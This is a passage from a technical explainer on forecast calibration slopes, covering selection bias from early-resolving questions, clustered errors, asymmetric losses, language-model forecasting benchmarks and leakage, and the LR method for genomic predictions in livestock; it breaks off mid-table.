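When the relationship between predictions and outcomes is curved, the slope depends on which cases are included. In the earlier invented example, predictions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 led to outcomes of 15, 15, 25 and 45. The slope is 1 for all four cases, but 0 for the lower two and 2 for the upper two. Given enough cases, fitting separate lines to the low and high predictions is a simple check for curvature.

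Selecting cases by their outcomes biases the slope, and such selection can be unintentional. Many forecasts concern whether an event will happen by a deadline. If the event happens, the question resolves at once, but otherwise it stays open until the deadline. Anyone who collects the resolved questions before the deadline will get too many events that happened.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, simulated a forecaster who knew the exact probability of each of 100,000 events. The forecasts looked too low at every check before the last deadline. The bias also appeared in data from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of the 2,018 events whose outcomes were known in August 2024, only 35 had deadlines that had not yet passed. Including those 35 raised the frequency of events for a given forecast by 1.47 percentage points.

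Including questions that resolve early can push the slope above or below 1, depending on the predictions. Suppose all the forecasts are calibrated and half of the questions have reached their deadlines. Among the other half, half of the events that will eventually happen have already happened, so those questions have resolved yes. Among all resolved questions, events forecast at 5% and 20% happened about 7% and 27% of the time, which gives a slope of 1.33. Events forecast at 80% and 95% happened about 86% and 97% of the time, which gives a slope of 0.73. Among only the questions that resolved early, every answer is yes, so the slope is 0.

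The same selection can make progress in AI look faster than forecasters expected. *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, an older post on the Effective Altruism Forum, counted 41 questions that asked for a date. Seven had resolved, six of them earlier than forecast. The other 34 were still open, and they probably included any events that would happen later than forecast.

Lehmann recommends dropping every question whose deadline has not passed, even if its answer is known. This can mean a long wait. The earthquake forecasts for California that the U.S. Geological Survey published in 2008 cover 30 years, so nobody can fully check them until 2038. A separate probability for each year would have allowed a fair test at any time.

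Tests of language models have the same problem. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, had resolved early. One was whether Sudan would experience a civil war before 2036. They would keep a question only if an evaluator could have verified its answer by now, whatever that answer turned out to be. They also warn against writing questions from old news articles, because journalists mostly report things that happened.

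### Dependent cases and extreme cases

The formula for the standard error assumes the cases are independent. Paleka and colleagues describe how a forecaster can gamble on a set of questions about American politics that all depend on one presidential election. Suppose there are 100 such questions and the election is a toss-up. The forecaster assumes that one candidate will win, and assigns 90% to the 50 events that this win would make likely and 10% to the other 50. If that candidate wins, 90% of the first group and 10% of the second happen, and the slope is 1. If the other candidate wins, the frequencies are reversed and the slope is −1. The formula gives a standard error of about 0.075 either way, but the slope depends entirely on who wins, so the 100 questions effectively amount to a single case.

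With weaker dependence, the variance of the estimated slope increases by a factor of roughly

1 + (m − 1) × r(p) × r(e)

where m is the number of cases in each group, r(p) is the correlation between predictions in the same group, and r(e) is the correlation between their errors. For 200 questions in groups of ten, with both correlations at 0.7, the factor is 5.4. The 200 questions then provide about as much information as 37 independent ones. Dependence of this kind does not bias the slope, but it makes the estimate less reliable than it looks.

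One solution is the cluster bootstrap, which Zhang and Stadie use to compare scores. It draws whole groups at random with replacement, repeats the calculation on each new sample, and measures how much the result varies. For monthly forecasts of annual inflation, *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) uses Newey-West standard errors, which allow for correlation between errors up to twelve months apart. Neither method is reliable with only a few independent groups or years.

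A single extreme case can also dominate the slope. *Evaluating heterogeneous forecasts for vintages of macroeconomic variables* (Franses and Welz, 2018) lists, for each year from 1996 to 2013, the range of forecasts of American economic growth made that May and the range of growth figures that statisticians published. A regression on the midpoints of these ranges gives a slope of 0.98 with a standard error of 0.10. But the recession year 2009, when both midpoints were close to −3%, accounts for two thirds of the variance in the predictions. Without it, the slope is 1.06 and the standard error doubles to 0.20. If growth in 2009 had been zero, the slope for all eighteen years would have been 0.65.

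Refitting the line with each case left out in turn shows which cases most affect the slope. Removing one permanently is harder to justify, since a deep recession, for example, is when a growth forecast matters most, so it is better to report the slope with and without it. Calculator hacking, which OpenAI underpredicted twentyfold, could affect the slope just as much in a regression on twenty rates.

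### Revised outcomes

Forecasts of official statistics can pass or fail depending on whether they are compared with the first release or a later revision. Franses and Welz compared the average growth forecast made in each month with both the first official figure and the figure available in September 2018. A p-value below 0.05 on the Mincer-Zarnowitz test counts as a failure.

| Month of forecast | Slope, first release | p-value | Slope, 2018 figures | p-value |
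|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 0.92 | 0.485 | 0.69 | 0.035 |
| May | 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.77 | 0.083 |
| December | 1.05 | 0.012 | 0.82 | 0.115 |

The March forecasts pass the test for a slope of 1 on the first release and fail it on the later figures, while the December forecasts do the opposite. By December the forecasters could predict the first release so closely that the standard error of the slope was only 0.018, which made even a small departure from 1 detectable. The December slope is further from 1 against the 2018 figures, but its standard error is 0.088, too large for the test to detect the departure.

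If the revisions had been random noise, they would not have changed the slope systematically. Because the predictions are the same in both regressions, the difference between the slopes is the slope of the revisions on the predictions. For May this is −0.23, meaning that revisions were on average 0.23 points lower for each extra percentage point of growth that forecasters had predicted.

The right verdict depends on which figure the forecasters were trying to predict, and nobody knows which it was. Franses and Welz propose avoiding the choice by regressing the range of published figures on the range of forecasts. They find the results more coherent, but the method has little statistical power. For example, forecasts made in May of the previous year narrowly pass with a slope of 0.12 and a standard error of 0.73.

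### When errors cost more in one direction

Forecasters sometimes have good reason to be wrong on average. Suppose an outcome is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the penalty for an error is the error squared, multiplied by 1.5 if the prediction was too high. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is then 4, although the average outcome is 5. Someone who checks many such forecasts will find a level bias of −1 and may conclude that the forecaster is irrational.

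In *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005) examined forecasts of growth in current-dollar output by 108 participants in the Survey of Professional Forecasters. Of these, 90 predicted too little growth on average, and 29 of the 108 failed the Mincer-Zarnowitz test at the 5% level. But when the test allowed errors in one direction to be worse for the forecaster than errors in the other, the failure rate in most versions fell to about the rate expected by chance. For many of the forecasters, it was enough to assume that predicting too much growth was only about one and a half times as bad as predicting too little.

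Elliott and colleagues limit how far unequal harm from overprediction and underprediction can excuse a bias. They require a single ratio of harms to explain several features of a forecaster's errors at once, such as their average and their relationship to her previous errors. They concede that such tests have little power on records this short. A different survey, which listed the forecasters' employers, provides some weak support. At the 10% level, the test that assumed equal harm rejected none of the six academics but six of the fifteen forecasters in banking. Banks may have had more reason than universities to fear errors in one direction.

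Treating errors in one direction as worse than errors in the other mainly affects the intercept. It changes the slope only if the typical size of the errors varies with the prediction. Suppose a second outcome is equally likely to be 10 or 30. Its average is 20, but the best forecast is 18. The forecasts for the two outcomes then differ by 14 while the average outcomes differ by 15, so the slope is 15/14, or about 1.07. To check whether the size of the errors varies with the prediction, Elliott and colleagues suggest regressing the absolute errors on the predictions.

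Even if a forecaster has reasons for biasing her predictions, a planner who wants to know the average outcome should correct the level bias, because errors have different consequences for the two of them. The planner should check the correction again if the forecaster's employer or incentives change.

### When caution improves accuracy

Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) argue in *Behavioral Machine Learning?* that good forecasters can also fail these tests because they rightly react less to noisy information. A forecaster with little data cannot reliably estimate how strongly to react to a signal. Regularization shrinks the estimated reaction towards zero. This biases the forecasts but also makes them less sensitive to noise in the data, so the total error can fall.

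In their model the forecast is a coefficient times a signal z, and a penalty λ reduces the coefficient by a factor of Var(z) / (Var(z) + λ). It follows that regressing outcomes on the shrunken predictions gives

b = 1 + λ / Var(z)

If the penalty is a quarter of the signal's variance, the slope is 1.25. Shrinkage therefore produces deflation, while noise in the predictions produces inflation.

The study's evidence comes from nearly 100,000 annual earnings forecasts for American companies. Its test regresses the forecast error on the latest revision to the forecast. A positive coefficient means the forecaster revised too little. The study applies this test to gradient boosting, a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, and varies the weight given to each tree. A lower weight means more regularization.

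The most accurate of the six reported settings, with a weight of 0.1, had a mean squared error of 0.901 but failed the test, with a coefficient of 0.058. A weight of 0.3 passed, with a coefficient indistinguishable from zero, but its mean squared error was 0.923, about 2% larger. Failing the test does not always go with better accuracy, however. Ridge regression, a simpler regularized method, overreacted strongly in its two-year forecasts, and its squared error was twice that of human analysts.

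The argument is weaker for the calibration slope than for a test on revisions. If regressing outcomes on predictions over a long record gives a slope of 1.25, spreading the predictions further from their mean would have reduced their squared error, so the forecaster shrank them more than was best for that record. She may still have chosen sensibly, because the best amount of shrinkage for that record could be calculated only after the outcomes were known.

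Whether to correct future predictions depends on how well one knows the slope. Leaving a wrong slope uncorrected adds (1 − b)² × Var(p) to the squared error. Correcting it with an estimate instead adds about SE(b)² × Var(p), if the new cases resemble the old ones. With a true slope of 0.8 and the twenty cases considered at the start, these come to 0.04 and 0.05 times Var(p), so the correction would slightly increase the error. With 200 cases, the second figure falls to 0.005 and the correction is clearly worthwhile. With a record of intermediate length, it may be best to move the estimated slope partway back towards 1 before using it, which is a form of regularization.

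## Forecasts made by language models

Most tests of language models as forecasters use yes-or-no questions, such as whether a bill will pass by June. For these questions, analysts usually estimate the calibration slope from the odds, which are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen. A 70% chance has odds of 70/30, or 2.33. The natural logarithm of the odds is called the log-odds, or logit. Following a proposal by the statistician David Cox in 1958, analysts fit

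logit P(y = 1) = a + b × logit(p)

where p is the stated probability and P(y = 1) is the probability that the event happens when the forecaster states p. Calibrated forecasts give a = 0 and b = 1.

The equation raises the stated odds to the power b and multiplies the result by e^a. Suppose that a = 0, b = 1.5, and the forecaster says 70%, which is odds of 0.7 / 0.3, or 2.33. Then 2.33 to the power 1.5 is 3.56, and odds of 3.56 are a probability of 3.56 / 4.56, or about 78%. A slope above 1 means the stated probabilities are too close to 50%, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme. The table shows both cases with a = 0. Probabilities below 50% mirror those above it.

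| Stated probability | Actual frequency if b = 0.5 | Actual frequency if b = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 55% | 65% |
| 70% | 60% | 78% |
| 80% | 67% | 89% |
| 90% | 75% | 96% |
| 95% | 81% | 99% |

The intercept, a, is easier to interpret here than in an ordinary regression. The log-odds of 50% are zero, so a is the log-odds that an event happens when the forecaster gives it a 50% chance. If a is −0.69, such events happen a third of the time.

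People can have very low calibration slopes. In *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026), 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancerous cells, and their slopes averaged about 0.28. On the fitted curve, a stated probability of 90% corresponds to a true frequency of about two thirds.

Forecasts of 0% and 100% have infinite log-odds, so an analyst has to replace them with less extreme values, and the calibration slope depends on which values they choose. For example, Cleo's rain forecasts were all 100% or 0%. Her slope is 0.30 if we change them to 99% and 1%, but 0.20 if we change them to 99.9% and 0.1%.

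### Hedging and Platt scaling

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system built at Bridgewater AIA Labs. The system runs a language model ten times on each question, and each run searches the news and returns a probability. A supervisor run then looks for disagreements among the ten, searches for facts that might resolve them, and replaces the average forecast with its own if it is confident in its answer. Finally, the system moves the resulting probability away from 50%.

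The team added this step because they found that language models make forecasts too close to 50%. For example, a model may forecast 60% for an event with a true probability of 85%. They suspect the cause is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Changing the model's instructions helped little.

The paper's two examples are less convincing than its overall results. One asked whether César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle record a month later. The model estimated that the record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its forecast from 98% to 97% to allow for unknowns. But the month included the Paris Olympics, so 97% may have been reasonable. In the other example, the model gave a 60% chance that an index of corporate bonds would rise over a month. The index did rise, but the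 model had estimated that it rises in about 61% of months. Calling 60% too low because the index rose would mean judging the forecast by its outcome, which rewards exaggeration.

Better evidence comes from correcting all the forecasts and seeing whether the score improves. Platt scaling, the log-odds counterpart of linear recalibration, applies a logistic calibration line to new forecasts. With an intercept of zero, the formula is

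corrected p = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

Alur and colleagues set b to √3 (about 1.73), a value that Neyman and Roughgarden proposed in 2022 for combining forecasts. This changes a forecast of 60% to 67% and a forecast of 97% to 99.8%.

Platt scaling is closely related to an older method called extremization, which averages the log-odds of several forecasts and multiplies the result by a constant. This is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of the odds and raising it to the power of that constant. For example, forecasts of 60% and 80% have odds of 1.5 and 4, with a geometric mean of 2.45, or 71%. Raising 2.45 to the power 1.73 gives 4.7, or about 83%. The combined forecast is more extreme than either original, which makes sense if the two forecasters had different evidence pointing the same way.

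The table gives Brier scores on 498 questions from ForecastBench, starting from the average of the ten runs. The uncorrected score was 0.1140.

| Correction | Fixed in advance | Fitted on the other ForecastBench questions | Fitted on a different question set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | 0.1076 | 0.1071 | 0.1104 |
| Extremization | 0.1085 | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | – | 0.1097 | 0.1134 |
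| Straight line | – | 0.1119 | 0.1125 |

Platt scaling with the fixed value reduced the score by about 6%. When the team fitted the correction on a different set of questions, they kept a little over half of that improvement. Isotonic regression, the more flexible method, lost most of its advantage on new questions.

Most of the improvement came from forecasts between 20% and 40% and between 60% and 80%. If the true slope is 1.73, correcting a forecast reduces its expected squared error by the square of the change in the forecast. The reduction is 0.013 for a forecast of 70%, but only about 0.001 for one of 55%, which the correction barely changes, and 0.002 for one of 95%, which is already close to 100%. The correction usually makes a forecast worse if it was on the wrong side of 50%.

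Averaging forecasts raises the slope, as it did for Zarnowitz's economists, and the AIA system averages ten, so the size of the correction does not measure how much a language model hedges in a single answer. The best value of b for the system's forecasts on these questions was 2.27. For superforecasters, people selected for their outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, it was 1.72, based on the median of about eight people's answers to each question. Because these forecasts came from people, a slope well above 1 can arise without reinforcement learning.

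Correcting only one side of a comparison can also change which side scores better. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of research by the forecasting site Metaculus, recounts a claim that a language model had beaten a human crowd on 177 questions. The model's original Brier score was 0.0999, worse than the crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the model's score to 0.0934, but nobody applied it to the crowd's forecasts. Alur and colleagues made a fairer comparison by also correcting the superforecasters' forecasts, using the value of b that gave them the best score. Their system still scored better, but its lead over the superforecasters' uncorrected forecasts (0.1076 against 0.1110) was small enough to be due to chance.

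### Leakage

The ForecastBench scores come from a backtest, so the outcomes may have leaked into the forecasts through the training text or through search.

To avoid testing a model that had been trained on the outcomes, Alur and colleagues chose OpenAI's o3, whose training data ended before the questions began. Search was harder to control. When they set the search service to exclude anything published after July 21, 2024, a search about the shares of the fashion company Tapestry still returned the price from July 2025, taken from a live display on a web page. A search about a chess player's rating returned an updated Wikipedia article that revealed his later results. Turning search off would have prevented these leaks but worsened the uncorrected score from 0.1140 to 0.1230.

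The team blocked some of the worst pages and used a language model to flag other leaks. To check the model, they read 502 search results and found that it had caught 16 of the 25 real leaks and wrongly flagged 65 other results. From these rates, they estimated that about 1.65% of all search results leaked something. Each question involves many searches, so the share of questions affected would be larger. If each question had ten results and leaks were independent, about 15% of questions would have at least one leak.

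The leaks seem to have had little effect on the score. Removing every flagged response changed the Brier score from 0.1159 to 0.1161. Replacing the forecast with 50% on every question that had five or more flags gave a score of 0.1166. These checks could miss leaks that the flagging model didn't recognise, but they would probably have revealed a large effect.

The same precautions failed with a different model. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b appeared to give the best forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.1076. The team then found that 17% of the model's searches had leaked, affecting 57% of the questions, and discarded the result.

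Leakage can also look like hedging. Suppose Ada's rain forecasts of 80% and 20% were perfectly calibrated, but a faint leak moves each one a tenth of the way towards the actual outcome. Her slope on the log-odds scale rises from 1 to about 1.3, because the leak makes her forecasts better at separating rainy days from dry ones without making them confident enough to match. A slope above 1 in a backtest is therefore weak evidence of hedging unless leakage is small. Leakage was probably small in the AIA study, because removing the flagged responses changed the AIA score by only 0.2%, whereas Ada's leak would reduce her squared error by 19%.

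The outcome can leak into a test even when every document the model reads predates it. A researcher who knows that a bill passed may give the model more of the articles that made its passage look likely. *Update Slope Is Bounded by Prior Calibration* (2026) reports that choosing evidence in this way substantially inflated a measure of how well models revise their forecasts, and that checking the evidence's contents did not reveal the problem. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not help either. The Metaculus review cites a study in which models told to pretend they did not know an outcome failed to do so convincingly.

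### Live tests

Asking about future events rules out these leaks. Alur and colleagues tried this in August 2025 with questions from open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs. On the 64 markets that closed by August 26, their system had a Brier score of 0.1002 and the market prices scored 0.1111, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some of those markets may have closed early because the event had happened, which would introduce the bias that Lehmann described.

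Live tests of calibration are still scarcer than live tests of accuracy. In one of the newest, *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), researchers asked seven language models for the probabilities of a home win, a draw and an away win 24 hours before each football match, then averaged the models' answers. The averages roughly matched the observed frequencies, with departures in some ranges of probability but no consistent bias. Since averaging tends to raise the calibration slope, the individual models' forecasts were probably somewhat more extreme than the averages.

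The researchers also asked each model for an overall confidence rating. The result the model forecast as most likely was correct in 50% of the matches with the lowest ratings and 73% of those with the highest. The ratings therefore helped identify the better forecasts, though they were not probabilities of being right.

The largest public tests mostly report accuracy. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, but it gave no calibration slope. The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and warns that its method of extending the comparison to newer questions becomes less reliable over time.

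A slope on ForecastBench's market questions would be hard to interpret because the systems receive the current market price with the question. A system that repeated the price would have the market's calibration. In *The copier line*, a pseudonymous forum post, Dominus (2026) calculates that 442 of the 527 forecasters tested by August 11, 2026 had scored worse than the price they were given, and that none had clearly beaten it after allowing for the number of comparisons.

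Metaculus ran a live tournament with 173 forecasting bots from January to April 2026. On 99 questions, it compared a team of the best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, using a score on which zero means equal accuracy. The bots averaged −1.25 (95% confidence interval −4.87 to 2.37), up from −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The gap in accuracy had nearly closed, but the scores do not show whether the bots' remaining errors came from too much confidence or too little.

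Other results from Metaculus tournaments give only weak evidence of whether bots are overconfident or too cautious. Platt scaling improved the Brier score of earlier bots by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions, which shows that their probabilities were miscalibrated, but the review doesn't give the direction. It also reports that, among the prize winners of autumn 2025, those who set a maximum and minimum probability for their bots tended to score higher. According to the review, this is probably because a bot that misreads one question and answers with near certainty can erase a season's gains. A bot could therefore be too cautious on most questions and still benefit from a limit on its most extreme answers.

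These tests usually have too few questions to estimate the slope precisely. For calibrated forecasts split evenly between 20% and 80%, the standard error of the log-odds slope is about 1.8 / √n, where n is the number of independent questions. With 64 questions, it is 0.23, so a forecaster with a true slope of 1 could easily have an estimated slope of 0.7 or 1.3. With 1,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.06.

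Models can be much too optimistic about their own abilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model stated its chance of solving each of 87 open problems in geometric analysis. Its average forecast was 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it solved nine. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by saying 50% every time. The level bias of 51 percentage points accounts for 0.264 of that score, or three quarters. Yet in 71% of the pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem, the model gave the solved problem a higher probability. Its forecasts could help a mathematician choose which problems to try first, but not estimate how many the model would solve.

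There is no good basis for calling current language models overconfident or underconfident in general. Combined forecasts of public events were too cautious in the AIA backtest and roughly calibrated in the football test, while the model that forecast its own success at mathematics was far too optimistic. A correction estimated on one kind of question may make forecasts on another kind worse. For example, applying the AIA correction to the mathematics forecasts would have raised every forecast that was above 50%, although the average forecast was already six times the success rate.

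Even a successful correction may not suit every user of the forecasts. The novices who judged blood cells practised with an image classifier that was right 94% of the time. Some saw its original, overly cautious probabilities, and others saw recalibrated ones. When the novices later worked alone, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities had become better calibrated, with an average slope of 0.55.

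### Forecasting the results of experiments

Language models can also forecast quantities. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, tested whether they can predict the results of experiments. A treatment effect is the change in an outcome that an intervention causes, such as the effect of a cash payment on school attendance. To make different outcomes comparable, Vivalt expressed the effects in standard deviations (SD) of the outcome.

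Economists often register the design of an experiment before they have its results. Vivalt gave descriptions of these designs to six language models and asked each for an average prediction and a range. The final sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers whose results first became public in 2026. For each model, she used only papers that appeared after its training data ended, so the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, forecast 862 effects from 21 papers released since May.

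Most treatment effects are small, so an error of 0.1 SD can be large by comparison. Vivalt therefore compared the forecasts with two simple alternatives: predicting zero every time and predicting the average effect in the other papers. The table shows the mean squared error with each paper given equal weight.

| Forecast | Papers since January 2026 | Papers since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.0398 | 0.0299 |
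| GPT-5.5 | 0.0323 | 0.0233 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0327 | 0.0226 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | – | 0.0226 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 0.0235 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 0.0213 |
| Always zero | 0.0856 | 0.0400 |
| Average of other papers | 0.0745 | 0.0348 |

Astra's squared error was 47% lower than the error from always predicting zero when each paper was weighted equally, and 36% lower when each question was. Some of the remaining error comes from the experiments, because a study with few participants measures the true effect imprecisely. For papers since May where the calculation was possible, subtracting this sampling error reduced Astra's squared error from 0.0236 to 0.0145.

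Vivalt checked calibration by grouping questions with similar forecasts and averaging the reported effects in each group. The averages generally rose with the forecasts. She also fitted a straight line to the individual questions for each model. On papers released since May, the slopes were 0.86 for Opus 4.8, 0.90 for Fable 5 and 0.86 for Astra. So when Astra predicted that one effect would be 0.10 SD larger than another, the reported difference averaged about 0.086 SD.

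A slope of 0.86 would mean mild inflation, but the sample may well be too small to distinguish it from 1. The 862 questions come from only 21 papers, or about 41 per paper, and forecasts about the same experiment tend to have similar errors. If the forecasts within a paper have a correlation of 0.5, and so do their errors, the questions provide about as much information as 78 independent ones.

Random variation between a model's answers explains little of why the calibration slope is below 1. When Vivalt repeated her requests, the two sets of forecasts had a correlation of about 0.97. Dividing the slope of 0.86 by 0.97 to correct for this variation raises it only to 0.89.

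Correcting the slope would not help much either, because the wrong slope accounts for at most about 4% of Astra's total squared error. The rest comes from differences between the forecast and actual effects that rescaling the forecasts cannot fix.

Vivalt asked the models for ranges that should contain the result 80% of the time. For five of the models, the ranges contained between 75% and 83% of results, but GPT-5.1's were too narrow and contained only 65%. Wider ranges generally went with larger errors, so the width of a range gave some indication of how hard an effect would be to predict.

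Vivalt took several precautions against leakage besides using papers newer than the training data. The models had no search tools. She checked sources such as conference abstracts and news reports for earlier disclosures of each result, and excluded any paper with one. She also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none for the papers she kept, although they recognised some from papers she had already excluded. She then removed the most accurately forecast papers one by one, assuming that leaked results would be among them, and the models still beat the average of the other papers. These checks would not necessarily detect cases where a researcher revised a registered plan after seeing early results.

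The selection of questions is a more serious limitation. Vivalt started with 14,103 questions and dropped about nine-tenths of them, largely because the papers didn't report a result that closely matched the question. The reviewers who judged the matches could not see the forecasts, so they could not favour accurate ones. But researchers decide what to report after seeing their results. If they left out effects that turned out to be small, the outcomes would have influenced which questions were kept. Vivalt also notes that experiments with detailed plans may be easier to forecast than others.

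### Why realistic answers are not enough

Another approach is to have a language model play the participants in an experiment. The researcher describes a person to the model, asks how that person would respond with and without the intervention, and compares the averages. Researchers often judge these simulations by how closely the answers resemble those of real people.

Li and Ji (2026) show in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* that how closely a simulation matches real people's answers is a poor test of whether it can estimate treatment effects. Suppose that real people's support for a policy averages 60 without a message and 62 with it, so the effect is 2 points. A simulation that gives 70 and 72 is wrong by 10 points both times but gets the effect right. A simulation that gives 59 and 65 is much closer to the real answers but puts the effect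 at 6 points. An error that is the same in both groups cancels out in the difference, but even small errors distort the estimate if they differ between the groups.

Li and Ji tested three small language models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) on data from an experiment that compared 11 ways of influencing climate attitudes and behaviour among 59,508 participants in 62 countries. The models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policies and environmental action on scales of 0 to 100. Their answers differed from the real ones by 24 to 26 points on average, about the same as the 23 to 24 points for two standard regression methods fitted to human data. But the language models' estimates of the treatment effects were off by about 9 points on average, compared with about 4 for the regressions.

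Li and Ji compared how realistic models' answers were under different instructions, using only participants who had received no intervention, as a researcher would have to do before running an experiment. Showing each model examples of similar people's answers produced the closest match, but it increased the error in the estimated treatment effects in eight of the nine combinations of model and outcome. For Claude's estimates of environmental action, the error rose from 8 points to 44. Instructions to reason through a psychological theory did not consistently make the answers more realistic, but they reduced the error in the effects in eight of the nine combinations.

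Part of the problem was that the models overstated how closely people's actions follow their beliefs. Belief in climate change correlated with environmental action at only 0.11 among the real participants, compared with 0.39 in the answers simulated by GPT-4o-mini.

Vivalt's results are compatible with these findings because she used a different method. She asked much stronger models for the treatment effects directly and scored them on those effects, whereas Li and Ji calculated effects from simulated answers. Larger models may also simulate people better, so their errors may not be as large.

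Li and Ji also had weaker protection against leakage, because they used completed experiments and presented them to the models as if the outcomes were unknown. Leakage matters less for a negative result, because if the models had seen the published findings, their estimates should have been closer to the real effects. But the same design could not have shown that a model was good at forecasting.

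## Using later predictions when the outcome has not arrived

Dairy breeders use genomic prediction, which estimates an animal's genetic merit from its DNA, to predict how good a bull's daughters will be and choose bulls long before they have any. Legarra and Reverter (2018), in *Semi-parametric estimates of population accuracy and bias of predictions of breeding values*, recall that in early use, young bulls with high genomic predictions turned out worse than predicted when breeders tested their offspring.

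Waiting for an animal's offspring takes years, and even then breeders can only infer its breeding value from its own records and those of its relatives. Legarra and Reverter therefore proposed predicting the same animals' breeding values twice and using the second prediction, made with more data, in place of the outcome. They called this the LR method, for linear regression.

### Predicting the same animals twice

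The breeder picks a group of animals, such as the young bulls up for selection, and predicts their breeding values from "partial" data, usually the records that existed at some cutoff date. She then adds the later records, which may include the bulls' offspring, and predicts again from the "whole" data. The method compares the early prediction, p, with the later one, w, using three main statistics.

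| Statistic | Formula | Estimates | Value if the early predictions are calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | average p − average w | Level bias | 0 |
| Slope | Cov(w, p) / Var(p) | Calibration slope | 1 |
| Correlation | Cov(w, p) / (SD(w) × SD(p)) | Accuracy of p divided by accuracy of w | Depends on how much the new data add |

Accuracy here means the correlation between predictions and true breeding values.

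Suppose the early predictions have a variance of 4, the later ones have a variance of 9, and their covariance is 4. The slope is 4/4 = 1, and the correlation is 4 / (2 × 3) = 0.67. The later predictions should vary more because more data help tell the animals apart. If the true breeding values have a variance of 16, the accuracy is √(4/16) = 0.5 for the early predictions and √(9/16) = 0.75 for the later ones. The ratio of these accuracies, 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67, equals the correlation.

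If the covariance were 2.8, the slope would be 0.7. Animals first predicted to be 10 kg above average would then have later predictions averaging only 7 kg above it. This suggests that the early predictions were inflated.

Legarra and Reverter tried the method on the yearling weights of 2,111 Brahman cattle. They hid a random half of the weights and made predictions, then restored the weights and predicted again, repeating this 1,000 times. For the animals with hidden weights, the slope averaged 0.925 for predictions from pedigrees and 0.975 for predictions from DNA. The correlations between the early and later predictions averaged 0.55 and 0.67, so the early predictions were about 55% and 67% as accurate as the later ones. A single split could easily mislead, though, because the slopes for DNA predictions ranged from 0.69 to 1.37, even though each split hid about a thousand weights.

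### Why the slope should be 1

The method assumes that Cov(w, p) = Var(p). The reasoning is the same as for outcomes, with the revision, w − p, replacing the error, so the equality holds if revisions are uncorrelated with the early predictions. They are uncorrelated if the early predictions make the best use of the early data, because then only new information can change the predictions, and its effect averages zero whatever the early prediction was. Yu and colleagues proved that the equality holds whenever each prediction equals the expected breeding value given the data, even if the model is non-linear.

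The assumption fails if the second prediction leaves out information that the first one used. Legarra and Reverter imagine a bull whose first prediction is based on his mother's record and whose second is based only on his offspring. Their formulas imply a slope of n / (n + λ), where n is the number of offspring and λ is larger for traits that depend less on genes. For a trait in which genes account for 40% of the variation, λ is normally 9, so the expected slope with nine offspring would be 0.5, even though each prediction is the best one possible from its own data. The same problem arises if we compare one forecaster's prediction with a later one by somebody who never saw her evidence.

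Legarra and Reverter also report that the expected slope falls below 1 when the group is small or closely related. In an invented example of how this could happen, a breeder working with the same trait predicts that each calf's genetic merit differs from the average by 40% as much as its weight does. These predictions are calibrated for unrelated calves. But full siblings share many genes, which halves the genetic variation among them from 0.4 to 0.2 and leaves the environmental variation at 0.6. Genes therefore account for 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6) = 25% of the variation in weight within a family, and the slope within the family is 25/40, or about 0.63.

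A better model would also use the siblings' records and avoid the error. If each prediction equals the expected true value given all the predictions in the group, the slope averages 1 in a group of any size. This is hard to reconcile with Legarra and Reverter's claim that even a perfect model gives a slope below 1. They left the size of the effect to later simulations. Their advice is sensible whether or not this claim is right. They recommend large groups, preferably several hundred animals from many families, and warn that breeders who rescale their predictions to make the slope exactly 1 may shrink them too much.

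### Errors that both predictions share

The LR method's main weakness is that it can't detect an error that both predictions share. If both are 10 kg too high, the difference between their averages is zero. Shared excess spread cancels out too. Suppose the early predictions are k times as spread out as they should be, and the later ones m times. The LR slope is then m/k, while the true calibration slope of the early predictions is 1/k. If both are one and a half times as spread out as they should be, the LR slope is 1, but the true slope is 0.67. An LR slope below 1 is also ambiguous, because the early predictions may be calibrated and the later ones not spread out enough.

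New data reveal an error only if they differ from the old data in a way that affects that error. Yu and colleagues simulated the weights of 1,500 pigs from 70 to 500 days of age and deliberately fitted the wrong type of growth curve. In one test, they made predictions for 1,000 pigs from the records of the other 500, then repeated the predictions with the 1,000 pigs' own records added. The early predictions had a level bias, but the difference of means averaged about zero, probably because both sets of records covered the same ages and the wrong curve fitted them equally badly. In the other test, the early records stopped at 300 days and the new ones covered later ages, and the difference of means revealed the bias. The slope revealed the wrong curve in both tests.

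Pardo, Legarra and colleagues (2024), in *On the ability of the LR method to detect bias*, simulated two problems common in beef cattle: pedigrees with some parents missing and some fathers wrong, and isolated herds that share few relatives. Because the cattle were simulated, they could compare the LR estimates with the true values. Level bias is expressed in genetic standard deviations.

| Simulation | True level bias | LR estimate | True slope | LR estimate |
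|---|---|---|---|---|
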